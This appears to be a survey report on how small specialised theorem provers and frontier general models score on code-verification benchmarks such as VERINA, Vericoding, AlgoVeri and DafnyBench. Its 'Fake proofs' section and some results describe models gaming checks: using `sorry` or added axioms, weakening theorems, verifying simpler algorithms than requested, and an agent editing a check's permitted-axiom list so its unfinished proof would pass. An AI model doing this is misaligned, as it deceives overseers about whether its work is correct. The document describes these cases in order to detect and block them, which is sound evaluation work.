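# Small specialised provers and frontier general models on software verification benchmarks

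## Background: verifying code, and the kinds of system compared

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended on every input it may receive. Testing checks the program's results on only some inputs, so it can expose bugs but can't rule them out. A proof can rule them out if someone has first written a specification, which is a statement in a formal language of what the program should do. A specification usually consists of a precondition, which limits the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which states how the result must relate to the input.

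Computer scientists have known how to verify software for over half a century but have verified only a tiny fraction of it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, attribute this to labour, since the proof takes far more human work than the program. AI systems can now do a good part of that work. Some of these systems are models trained for formal proof, a few of them small and free to download; the others are general-purpose models from the leading labs. Which kind does better depends on the task, what counts as a success and how much computing each system may use, and published scores often differ in all three at once.

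### One function, two proofs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, work through a small function, FindSingleNumber, which takes a list of integers and returns the one that occurs only once. Given 4, 7, 4 it returns 7. The precondition is that every number in the list occurs once or twice and that exactly one of them occurs once. The postcondition is that the list is not empty, that the result occurs exactly once in it, and that every other number occurs twice. The code walks down the list, counts how often each element occurs in the whole list, and returns the first element with a count of one. With P for the precondition, C for the code and Q for the postcondition, the theorem to prove is

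∀x, P(x) → Q(x, C(x))

or in words: for every input that meets the precondition, the output meets the postcondition.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a function with its precondition and postcondition, and the verifier turns them into proof obligations (also called verification conditions), which are logical statements that together imply the program is correct. The verifier passes these to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides formulas over arithmetic, arrays and similar theories. Verus does much the same for Rust programs.

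Suppose the Dafny version of FindSingleNumber uses a loop. The solver cannot follow a loop through an unlimited number of passes, so the program must include a loop invariant, a fact that holds before every pass. Here the invariant is "no element examined so far occurs exactly once". The proof obligations are then manageable. The invariant holds at the start, when no element has been examined. It still holds after each pass that does not return, because the element just examined had a count other than one. The loop must return before the list ends, since otherwise no element would occur exactly once, which contradicts the precondition. When the loop returns an element, the test it has just made shows that the count is one. The remaining claim, that every other number occurs twice, follows from the precondition, though the solver may need a hint, such as an extra assertion or a short lemma,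 to prove it. The invariant and the hint are the annotations, and they take a few lines for a function this size.

Some programs need many annotations to be verified. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites a linked-list library in C that needed about 600 lines of annotations for Frama-C, a widely used verifier, which is nearly as long as the library itself.

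Lean is a proof assistant in which the user writes a proof as a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Li and colleagues' system found a proof of FindSingleNumber with six lemmas and more than 130 lines. One lemma shows that the program's own counting helper agrees with the counting function in Lean's library, because the library has no facts about the helper. Another uses the precondition to show that some element occurs exactly once. A third serves the same purpose as the Dafny invariant. It shows, by induction on the unexamined part of the list, that the scan returns an element occurring once whenever there is one left to find. The remaining three show that the function's result occurs once, that no other element does, and that every other element therefore occurs twice.

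Lean takes more work than Dafny, but its users have less to trust. Dafny's result depends on the verifier's translation and on the solver, both of them large programs. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof, so it does not matter how the proof was produced. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for constructing expressions in Lean's logic and checking that they are correct. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, also has a kernel. Li and colleagues give another reason to prefer Lean for AI: a failed obligation in Dafny typically produces a timeout or a generic counterexample, while Lean reports the exact goal that is still open, which is more useful to a model.

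### What the benchmarks set

Some benchmarks give the system both the specification and the code and ask only for the proof. One track of VERINA, a set of 189 short Lean programs, does this. NTP4VC, from Xu and colleagues, is similar but supplies 600 individual proof obligations instead of programs. DafnyBench sets the equivalent task for a solver-based language. It supplies 782 Dafny programs, and the system has to add the annotations the solver needs to finish the proof.

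In a different task, which Bursuc and colleagues call vericoding, the system is given only the specification and writes the code and proof together. It may change the code partway through if a different implementation is easier to prove, but this also lets it avoid the intended problem. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a vericoding benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, reports cases where models verified a simpler algorithm than the one requested, for example a union-find structure without path compression, its standard speed-up. The verifier accepted these solutions because the specification constrained only the result, so Zhao and colleagues had to add a language model as a second judge.

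The last task is to write the specification from an English description. VERINA and CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, both include this task. It is the hardest to grade because a proof checker has nothing to check a specification against unless the benchmark supplies a reference version. A score on any one of these tasks is poor evidence about the others. For example, a system that can prove theorems about other people's code may still be unable to state the right theorem.

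### Size, training and harness

The phrase "small versus frontier" runs together three properties that vary separately.

A model's size is its number of parameters. Some models use only part of their network for each token of text, so their size may be reported as either the total or the number used per token. In this report, a small model uses at most a few tens of billions of parameters per token, and the small models in the cases below range from 0.5 to 35 billion.

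A model is a specialised prover, whatever its size, if its developers trained it mainly on formal proofs, usually with the proof checker's result as the reward.

The harness is the software around the model. It can run the proof checker, return the errors to the model, split a large goal into lemmas and decide when to try again. With the simplest harness, the model writes the whole proof in one attempt.

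| System | Parameters | Trained for proof | Harness in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion in total | yes, mainly mathematics | whole proofs, sampled independently |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | yes, mainly mathematics | whole proofs, sampled independently |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | 8 billion | yes, on code | splits goals, tests lemmas, repairs proofs |
| EasyProver | not public (Anthropic's Fable 5) | no extra training | many agents in parallel, with Lean tools |
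| Aristotle | a closed service, not a single model | yes | part of the service |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is as specialised as any system in the table, but it is not small. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, cannot be classified by size because it is a complete product, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model is a component. Customers submit a statement to Aristotle and receive a proof, which it produces using some combination of models, proof search and Lean.

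The harness can matter as much as the model. When Li and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open general model, inside their own search procedure, its success rate on VERINA rose from 20.1% to 44.9% with no further training. So when a small specialised prover with an elaborate harness beats a frontier model that gets one attempt at each proof, the result is weak evidence about the effects of size or training.

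The specialised provers became known for their results in mathematics. In August 2025 Seed-Prover, a prover from ByteDance, scored 99.6% on miniF2F, a set of formalised competition problems, and over 50% on PutnamBench, which draws on a hard undergraduate competition. Such scores no longer set specialised provers apart from general models. In October 2026 Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that EasyProver, which runs on a general model with no additional training, had proved 669 of PutnamBench's 672 problems.

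People who want proofs of safety for AI-written software have reason to care more about code benchmarks than about olympiad problems. As Bursuc and colleagues argue, models already write a large share of new code, and testing misses flaws such as Shellshock, which sat in a standard Unix component for 25 years. If the model has to deliver a proof along with the program, a reviewer can read the specification and run the checker without having to trust the model. Whether this is practical depends on how well and how cheaply AI can prove the obligations that come from real programs, and Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that a single code repository can contain hundreds or thousands of them. An olympiad score measures skill on a few very hard problems whose vocabulary comes from an extensive existing library.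 The argument for proofs is limited because a proof protects only against what the specification covers, and much of what people mean by "safe" has no agreed formal statement.

### Repeated attempts

A proof checker makes repeated attempts useful because it rejects the failures, so the user doesn't have to work out which attempt to believe. If a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem at each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Benchmarks report success over repeated attempts as pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves.

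Repeated sampling produces no false positives only because the checker rejects every bad answer. If a grader wrongly passed 1% of bad answers, at least one of 128 bad answers would get through about 72% of the time.

Pass@k eventually levels off as k grows, and it can do so below 100%. The score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks, where p is the model's chance of solving a given task in one attempt. If a model has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@128 is about 46%, but more sampling cannot raise it above 50%. Li and colleagues saw this kind of plateau in the provers they compared with their own.

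Sampling generates each proof from scratch, while a repair loop returns the checker's error messages to the model and has it revise the failed proof. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts per task on most of their benchmark. Zhao and colleagues allowed most models 15 rounds of repair, and also ran ten such sequences in parallel for the open models. They found that a strong general model kept improving from round to round, while the open model they compared it with soon stopped improving, so fresh samples may be a better use of money for a weaker model.

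An "attempt" therefore means different things in different studies. For Li and colleagues' baselines, an attempt is one proof written in a single pass, or one search, and each baseline had 128 attempts. Yao and colleagues gave every system one attempt per problem, but on single functions that attempt could last five hours and cost $30. A pass@1 in their study can easily cost more than a pass@128 for Li and colleagues' baselines. Li and colleagues say they did not match computing budgets between their system and its rivals.

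Scores also differ in what counts as solved. Some benchmark statements are false because the code has a bug or the specification contains a mistake, and the right answer is then a refutation, a proof of the statement's negation. A task is resolved if a system has either proved or refuted the statement. Li and colleagues' system produced counterexamples to 23 of VERINA's 189 tasks, so no sound prover could have proved more than 166 (88%) in the version they tested. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver resolved all 189. This is consistent with that limit because resolved tasks include refutations, but it also means the figure is not comparable with another system's proof rate.

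### Fake proofs

The case for repeated sampling assumes that anything that passes the check is a real proof, but compiling in Lean is not a strict enough check. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cloud service for checking Lean proofs, lists the usual ways a file can compile without proving the intended theorem. The file can contain `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof that triggers only a warning. It can add an axiom, which in the extreme case is the statement to be proved. Or it can make the theorem easy by adding a hypothesis or dropping a conclusion. Dafny and Verus have similar loopholes, such as an instruction to assume something false, from which anything can be proved.

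*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an agent working on a large Lean project. When its unfinished proof failed an automatic check on axioms, the agent added `sorry` to the check's list of permitted axioms. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and it never reached the main branch.

Evaluators block each of these routes separately. Ganguly and colleagues prevent changes to the theorem by freezing the file up to and including its statement, so that only the proof can change. To catch gaps and added axioms, evaluators use Lean to list the axioms the finished proof depends on. A gap appears in this list as an axiom, and the usual rule admits only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic (propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound). The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the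 same class as deliberately malicious ones. For these it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox, matches the theorem against a trusted copy, and can check the result with several independently written kernels. Yao and colleagues also use a language model to review each accepted proof, and they audit a random sample by hand.

Stricter checking takes longer, which matters most in training, where a developer may check thousands of candidates at each step and a lax checker would teach the model to game the reward. On 1,000 real requests, Xin and colleagues measured a median of 95.7 seconds for comparator and 0.97 seconds for their own lighter check, which looks for gaps, axioms and altered statements but does not replay everything through the kernel. The two agreed on all 938 requests for which comparator finished in time. This is decent evidence that the lighter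 check catches the fake proofs models currently produce, though Xin and colleagues concede that someone could craft a proof to get past it.

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) contains the one broad audit of small specialised provers. It reports the axioms behind every proof that compiled across four benchmarks, and finds no hidden gaps in the output of Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Kimina series.

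None of these checks can establish that the theorem was the right one to prove. Bursuc and colleagues manually reviewed a sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from one language to another, even though the proofs were valid.

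## The same specification in Dafny, Verus and Lean

Changing the proof language can affect a model's score more than changing the model. The largest body of evidence comes from Bursuc and colleagues, who in September 2025 ran nine off-the-shelf models on vericoding tasks in three languages. Counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

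### The Vericoding benchmark

The Vericoding benchmark holds 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Some came from existing verification benchmarks, including VERINA, CLEVER and DafnyBench, with the code and proofs deleted. Others came from ordinary programming exercises or the documentation for NumPy, a numerical library, and most of these first needed a formal specification. A language model translated specifications between the three languages, revising each translation until it compiled, and a model acting as judge compared the result with the original. Compilation and quality checks left 10,868 usable tasks.

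Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a set of tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the verifier's error messages after each failed attempt. The 55,397 runs cost about $25,000. The models wrote code easily but had much more trouble with the proofs. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, excluding 4,006 Lean tasks that Bursuc and colleagues scored separately because those tasks had weaker specifications.

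| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
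| At least one of the nine | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The headline figures in the last row are the combined results of nine models, which had up to 45 attempts between them on most tasks. The best single model solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. The models differed more in the harder languages. The best model solved less than twice as many tasks as the worst in Dafny and about five times as many in Verus, while the worst model in Lean solved almost nothing. GPT-5 mini was within a percentage point of the best model in Dafny but solved only a third as many Lean tasks as GPT-5.

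Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Verus is a newer language, and it separates the mathematical types used in specifications from the machine types used in running code, so a proof must handle details such as overflow. For Lean, they think the models were trained mostly on mathematics, and they point out that a person writing Lean sees the proof state continuously, while their models saw it at most five times. Tasks that used a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs also lowered the Lean score. They made up about a quarter of the Lean tasks, and all nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without these tasks, the combined Lean score would be about 33%.

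### Identical contracts

The specifications were also unequal. Zhao and colleagues cite the longest increasing subsequence task, where the program must return the length of the longest increasing sequence that can be picked out of an array in order. Vericoding's Dafny and Verus specifications require only that the result lie between zero and the length of the array, so a program that always returns zero passes. The Lean specification requires the correct answer, so a higher success rate in Dafny on this task would not be evidence about the language.

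AlgoVeri, which Zhao and colleagues released in February 2026, removes this problem. Experts in formal methods wrote the contracts for its 77 textbook algorithms by hand, so that each contract has the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In AlgoVeri's version of the example, all three contracts require that an increasing subsequence of the returned length exists and that none is longer. For some of the hardest problems, Zhao and colleagues also used Lean to prove that each clause can be satisfied and that dropping any clause would admit incorrect programs.

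The algorithms include sorting, heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths and maximum flow. Many are hard to verify because correctness depends on a property of the whole data structure. For example, proving that one rotation in a red-black tree keeps neighbouring elements in order is fairly easy, but proving a full insertion correct is much harder because every path from the root to a leaf must still contain the same number of black nodes.

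In the scores below, a solution counts only if the verifier accepts it and the language-model judge classifies it as implementing the requested algorithm. A budget of 10 × 15 means ten independent sequences of 15 repair rounds each.

| Model | Budget | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1 × 8 | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 × 15 | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 × 15 | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
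| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 × 15 | 13.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 × 15 | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 × 15 | 33.8% | 10.4% | 5.2% |

Models still solve more problems in Dafny than in Verus or Lean when the specification is the same. Gemini 3 Flash solved about five times as many problems in Dafny as in Lean. On Vericoding, the ratio was just under four for GPT-5 and just over six for Claude Opus 4.1. It is much less certain whether models do better in Verus or Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex scored the same in both, and GPT-OSS-120B did better in Lean when it had ten sequences. On Vericoding's large-number tasks, the nine models together solved 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus.

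To give each specification the same meaning in all three languages, Zhao and colleagues avoided the recursive definitions that a Lean user would normally choose for problems such as the longest increasing subsequence. They acknowledge that the resulting specifications can be unidiomatic in Lean. Part of Lean's deficit may therefore come from the style of the specifications.

### Linear search in three languages

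Zhao and colleagues print full solutions in all three languages for a linear search, which shows where the extra work comes from. The input is a sorted list s and a target value. The program returns r, the first position whose element is at least the target, or the length of the list if there is no such element. For positions i inside the list, the main part of the postcondition is

s[i] < target for all i < r, and s[i] ≥ target for all i ≥ r

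The Dafny program keeps two numbers, r, which starts at zero, and high, which starts at the length of the list. While r is less than high, the program adds one to r if s[r] is below the target. Otherwise it sets high to r, which ends the loop. The proof needs invariants stating that r and high stay in range, that every element before r is below the target, and that every element from high onwards is at least the target. When the loop ends, r equals high, so the last two invariants are the postcondition. At the point where the scan stops, the program also asserts that every element from r onwards is at least the target. The solver proves this from the fact that the list is sorted.

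The Verus program has the same loop and needs the same invariants, with several additions. The invariants must repeat that the list is sorted, because Verus normally checks a loop's body without the facts established before the loop. The author also names a quantity that shrinks on every pass (high minus the current position) to show that the loop ends, which Dafny can usually work out. Rust stores positions as machine integers while the proof uses mathematical ones, so the proof converts between them, and a missing conversion can make verification fail even when the reasoning is right. The assertion that Dafny accepted on its own gets a short proof, which points the solver to the one consequence of sortedness it needs, that the current element is no larger than any later one.

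The Lean solution replaces the loop with a recursive function. Its arguments are a position i, a proof that i is within range, and a proof that every element before i is below the target. It returns a position together with a proof that the position meets the postcondition. The author has to handle three cases:

- If s[i] is at least the target, the answer is i. The proof must then show that every later element is also at least the target, which takes one argument for position i itself and another, using sortedness, for the positions after it.
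- If s[i] is below the target, the function calls itself on i + 1. It must pass along a new proof that every element before i + 1 is below the target, again with one argument for the old positions and one for the new.
- If i has reached the end of the list, no elements remain and simple arithmetic finishes the proof.

The author must also show that the recursion ends, and a short final theorem extracts the result. An automatic tactic does the arithmetic, but the author must write out each case split and know that the library lemma "if a ≤ b and b ≤ c then a ≤ c" for integers is named `Int.le_trans`. In Dafny the solver does nearly all of this.

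### Errors and repair

Zhao and colleagues sorted Gemini 3 Flash's errors by type over its 15 rounds, and the pattern fits the example. In Dafny, the syntax and type errors mostly disappeared within a few rounds, and the model used its remaining rounds on proof obligations that failed. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end, so many attempts never reached the solver. In Lean, the model often cited lemmas or tactics that do not exist, and it frequently misapplied real ones.

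Repair therefore helps some models more than others. Gemini nearly tripled its success rate in Dafny over the 15 rounds, while GPT-OSS-120B levelled off by the third or fourth round in every language. To test whether the later rounds were useful, Zhao and colleagues fixed the total number of answers GPT-OSS could generate and compared independent first attempts with fewer, longer repair sequences. The repair sequences did no better in any language and often did worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may use an error message as extra context for a new guess, without working out what went wrong. The comparison covers only one open and one proprietary model, so it is limited evidence about open models in general.

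### Rankings that change with the language

In the AlgoVeri table, the open models Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B both had a budget of ten sequences. Qwen3-Next-80B solved more problems in Dafny (26 to 22) but fewer in Lean (4 to 11). With one sequence each, Gemini 3 Flash solved about three times as many Dafny problems as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two were nearly level in Lean. Each of the 77 problems is worth 1.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little, but the reversal between Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-OSS-120B is too large to dismiss easily.

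Most specialised provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Code-Prover, write only Lean, and small models trained for Dafny or Verus are rarer. Most head-to-head results therefore come from Lean, where general models did worst in 2025 and where knowing Lean's tactics and library helps most. Those skills are of little direct use in Dafny, where a general model with five attempts could already solve two thirds of Vericoding's Dafny tasks. A specialised prover's win in Lean therefore gives little reason to expect that a similar model would win in Dafny.

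### How the scores have aged

DafnyBench, where the model only adds the missing annotations, has the longest record of scores.

| System | Date | Attempts | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | June 2024 | up to 10 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | up to 10 | 89.2% |
| At least one of nine models | September 2025 | up to 10 each | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | 1 | 68.5% |
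| AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro | June 2026 | up to 20 | 92.7% |

Bursuc and colleagues reported a rise from 68% to 96% between 2024 and 2025, but the later figure combines nine models. The like-for-like rise is from 68% to 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that reports the same experiment, describes the rise as progress on localised repair, which is a narrower task than writing verified programs.

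The 2026 rows come from *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that gives a general model the verifier's errors and running notes on its earlier attempts. In a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro only matched what Claude 3 Opus had managed with ten, so the number of attempts matters as much here as the model. *AxDafny* reports a 6.5-point gain over an earlier system that reached 86.2%, but Claude Opus 4.1 had already passed that system with a plain repair loop, and the gain over Opus 4.1 is 3.5 points.

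Scores fall again when the model must also write the program. Breen and colleagues translated 250 competition problems into Dafny, and their system verified solutions to 56.4% of them overall and 28% of the hard ones. Only 32 of 75 verified solutions to easy problems passed the original competition tests when compiled to Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, which the specifications did not limit, and the translation to Python caused some of the delay.

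The Lean scores became outdated faster. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Leo Yao (2026) reran 423 of Vericoding's Lean tasks on newer models. With reasoning off and the original five-attempt loop, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. Yao then turned reasoning on, kept earlier attempts in the conversation and added a search tool for Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% with ten model calls and 95.0% with fifty. Much of Lean's apparent difficulty in 2025 therefore came from a harness that gave the model little feedback and no way to look up lemma names. Weaker models gained less, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 57.0% with fifty calls.

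In October 2026, Shuangjie Yao and colleagues tested three newer models on the Lean part of AlgoVeri. They supplied the code and asked only for the proof, so their scores are not comparable with the 7.8% above. Scores ranged from 58.4% to 93.5%, and the order of the models depended on the harness. In a simple loop of proposing, compiling and retrying, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 76.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%. When each model ran in its own developer's coding agent, the order reversed, with DeepSeek at 79.2%, Gemini at 71.4% and GPT at 67.5%. Ganguly and colleagues list Goedel-Code-Prover at 62.3% on the Lean part and report that EasyProver solved all 77 tasks. None of these later studies reran AlgoVeri in Dafny or Verus, so they don't show whether Dafny still has an advantage when a model has a strong harness.

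## VERINA: short Lean programs with specifications

In 2025 the best score for a single proof attempt on VERINA's 189 tasks was 11.2%. By May 2026 a company was reporting 100%. The systems had improved a great deal, but the two results also differ in the amount of computing used and the definition of success. The 100% almost certainly includes statements the system disproved.

### The tasks

The tasks in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) come from three sources. The researchers translated 49 by hand from MBPP-DFY-50, a set of verified Dafny programs. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to translate another 59 from CloverBench, also in Dafny, and corrected the results. The remaining 81 began as coursework in which students learning program verification used Lean to solve problems from sites such as LeetCode. Ye and colleagues call the 108 translated tasks VERINA-A and the 81 student tasks VERINA-B, and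 found VERINA-B much harder for the models.

Half of the programs have nine lines of code or fewer, and none has more than 38. Half of the specifications fit in four lines, though the longest has 62. Each task also has an English description and a set of tests. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task, and they wrote full proofs for 46 of them as a further check. FindSingleNumber, the function with the 130-line proof described earlier, is in VERINA-B.

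An easy task, removeElement, takes an array s and a position k and returns the array without the element at k. The precondition is k < size(s). The postcondition on the result r has three parts:

- size(r) = size(s) − 1
- r[i] = s[i] for every i < k
- r[i] = s[i + 1] for every i ≥ k that lies within r

The code is a single call to a library function. A positive test pairs the input [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2 with the correct output [1, 2, 4, 5]. Negative tests break one of the conditions. One sets k = 5, which is outside the array, and three others give wrong outputs: [1, 2, 4] is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] changes an element before position k, and [1, 2, 4, 4] changes one after it.

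### Separate scores for code, specification and proof

In the code task, the model writes a program from the description, and the benchmark runs it on the positive tests. OpenAI's o3 did best with 72.6%. Of its programs, 25.8% did not compile, and only 1.6% compiled but failed a test. On FindSingleNumber, the smaller o4-mini correctly chose to combine all the numbers with XOR, so that the pairs cancel and the single number remains, but it called `Int.xor`, a function that Lean's library does not have.

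For specifications, Ye and colleagues compare the model's version with their own. Write P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the model's. Four implications must hold for every input x and output y:

- P(x) → P′(x), so the model's precondition excludes no valid input
- P′(x) → P(x), so it admits no invalid input
- P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y), so the model's postcondition accepts no wrong output
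- P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y), so it rejects no right output

Ye and colleagues call the first and third of these soundness and the other two completeness. In removeElement, the precondition k < size(s) − 1 would be unsound because it excludes the last position, and k < size(s) + 1 would be incomplete because it admits a position past the end.

Ideally a prover would settle all four, but o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 proved both properties for fewer than 4% of the specifications they tried. The benchmark therefore uses tests instead, with randomly generated values for any variables that the tests leave open. The researchers checked 20 specifications that the tests accepted and the provers could not confirm, and agreed with the tests on all 20. By this method, 52.3% of o3's specifications were sound and complete.

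For proofs, the model receives the description, the code and the reference specification. Lean checks the result, and a file containing `sorry` fails. VERINA also has an end-to-end track, in which the model must write the code, specification and proof from the English description alone. The proof must show that the code meets the reference specification. Otherwise the model could write a specification that restates its own code, which would make the proof trivial. In 2025 o3 got both the code and the specification right on 41.2% of tasks, but no model got the code, specification and proof all right on more than 3.2%.

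### Specialised provers led in 2025

On the proof track, o3 proved 4.9% of the tasks in one attempt and o4-mini proved 3.6%. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover with 32 billion parameters, proved 11.2%, more than twice o3's rate. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, another specialised prover, also beat every general model.

The paper's abstract calls o3 "the best model", which is true only among general-purpose models. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark*, a blog post from January 2026, correctly puts the specialised provers first, at about 11%. It names o4-mini as the best general model, probably because it used an earlier version of the results that did not include o3.

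These scores depend on details of the set-up. Ye and colleagues limited each answer to 10,000 tokens, which may have left the reasoning models little room for a long proof. They also gave the two specialised provers their own prompt formats, because with the standard prompt both failed to produce output in the required form and scored 0%.

Ye and colleagues then let six models revise their proofs for up to 64 rounds, using Lean's error messages. The highest score rose to 20.1%. o4-mini gained mostly on the easier tasks, rising from 7.4% to 22.2% on VERINA-A and from 1.2% to 6.2% on VERINA-B, which brought its overall score to about 15%. The specialised provers generally stayed ahead of the general models, but o4-mini gained more from repair on VERINA-B than they did. Training on formal proof thus seems to have given the smallest advantage on the hardest tasks, although VERINA-B has only 81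 tasks, so this rests on a handful of proofs.

Repair beat independent attempts for both kinds of model when the two methods had the same number of queries. Zhao and colleagues found no such benefit for GPT-OSS-120B on AlgoVeri, so the value of error messages probably varies with the model and the difficulty of the task. Repair also beat COPRA, a more elaborate harness in which a model searches through a tree of possible proof steps. COPRA reached 7.9% with o4-mini on a limit of 350,000 tokens per task, while repair reached 14.3% with the same limit.

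The general models failed in different ways. Almost half of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failed proofs contained `sorry` or a similar cheat, and more than three quarters of Gemini 2.5 Flash's left some goal unproved. Using nonexistent tactics, lemmas or other names caused between 13% and 36% of failures, depending on the model. Successful proofs grew longer with each round of repair. Human proofs in the benchmark average 170 characters, while Gemini's averaged more than 1,200 after 64 rounds, partly because the models spelled out steps that Lean's automatic tactics would have handled.

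### Claude Opus 4.5 and a simple array

The January 2026 post reports an independent run of Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the newest frontier models. Its author allowed 16 rounds of repair to save money, and believed the specialised provers had needed 64 to reach their 11%. Opus 4.5 scored roughly the same, which the post presents as mildly encouraging for general models.

That reading is mistaken because the provers' 11% is their score for one attempt, and with 64 rounds the best score was 20.1%. Opus 4.5 needed up to 16 rounds of feedback to match the score Goedel-Prover-V2 got without any, so the run is better evidence that specialised training still helped at the start of 2026. However, it is a single run by one person, and a harness with a lemma search might have changed the result.

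The post also describes a trivial-looking task that Opus 4.5 failed. The program takes an array of at least eight integers, adds 3 to element 4 and sets element 7 to 516. The postcondition is that these two changes have been made and every other element is unchanged. SMT solvers have a built-in rule that, after a write to position j, reading position i gives the new value if i = j and the old value otherwise. Applying this rule twice proves the postcondition, so a Dafny user would need no annotations. In Lean, the proof has to apply the corresponding library lemmas case by case and show that each index is within range. Some VERINA tasks therefore test fluency in Lean more than reasoning about programs, which suits models trained on large amounts of Lean.

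### Proved and refuted tasks

In December 2025, Shanker (2025) announced a far higher score for Harmonic's prover service in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. Aristotle had proved 160 of the 189 statements (84.7%) and refuted 23 (12.2%), leaving six open. The 96.8% that the title describes as proof generation includes the refutations.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives examples of both. One of the proofs concerns the longest increasing subsequence. VERINA's postcondition builds a list of every subsequence of the input, keeps the increasing ones, and requires the program's answer to be the greatest length among them. This postcondition is stricter than those in Vericoding's Dafny and Verus versions of the task. The proof has to relate the program's calculation to that list.

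The refutation concerns a function that returns the k most frequent integers in a list. Aristotle's counterexample is the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, so the answer should contain those two numbers. The postcondition also requires equally frequent numbers to be in the order they first appear in the list, so the answer must be 4, 1. The program does not meet this requirement. Harmonic blames the postcondition, which it considers badly stated for ties. A refutation shows only that the code and the specification disagree, and someone still has to decide which to change.

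Harmonic's refutation ends with `native_decide`, a tactic that has Lean compile the check to machine code, run it and accept the answer. The proof therefore relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. An evaluator who accepts only the three standard axioms would reject the proof. Relying on the compiler hardly matters for a list of five numbers, since anyone can run the program and check the output.

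The refutations show that VERINA's quality control missed 23 mismatches, even though Ye and colleagues' tests exercised every line of every reference program and all the reference code and specifications passed them. A test suite can run every line of the frequency function, for example, without including a tie in the order that causes trouble. None of the 46 statements that the researchers had proved themselves can be false, so the 23 false ones must be among the other 143, or about one in six of those. The missed mismatches also cast some doubt on VERINA's scores for model-written specifications, which depend mainly on the same kind of testing.

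### Why "proved" and "resolved" are different scores

Refuting a statement takes different skills from proving one, and on VERINA it is much easier. Li and colleagues found their 23 counterexamples with a tool that generates inputs and looks for one on which the statement fails. If Aristotle's proofs are sound, those 23 tasks must all be among the 29 that Aristotle refuted or left open, so the two sets of refutations share at least 17 tasks.

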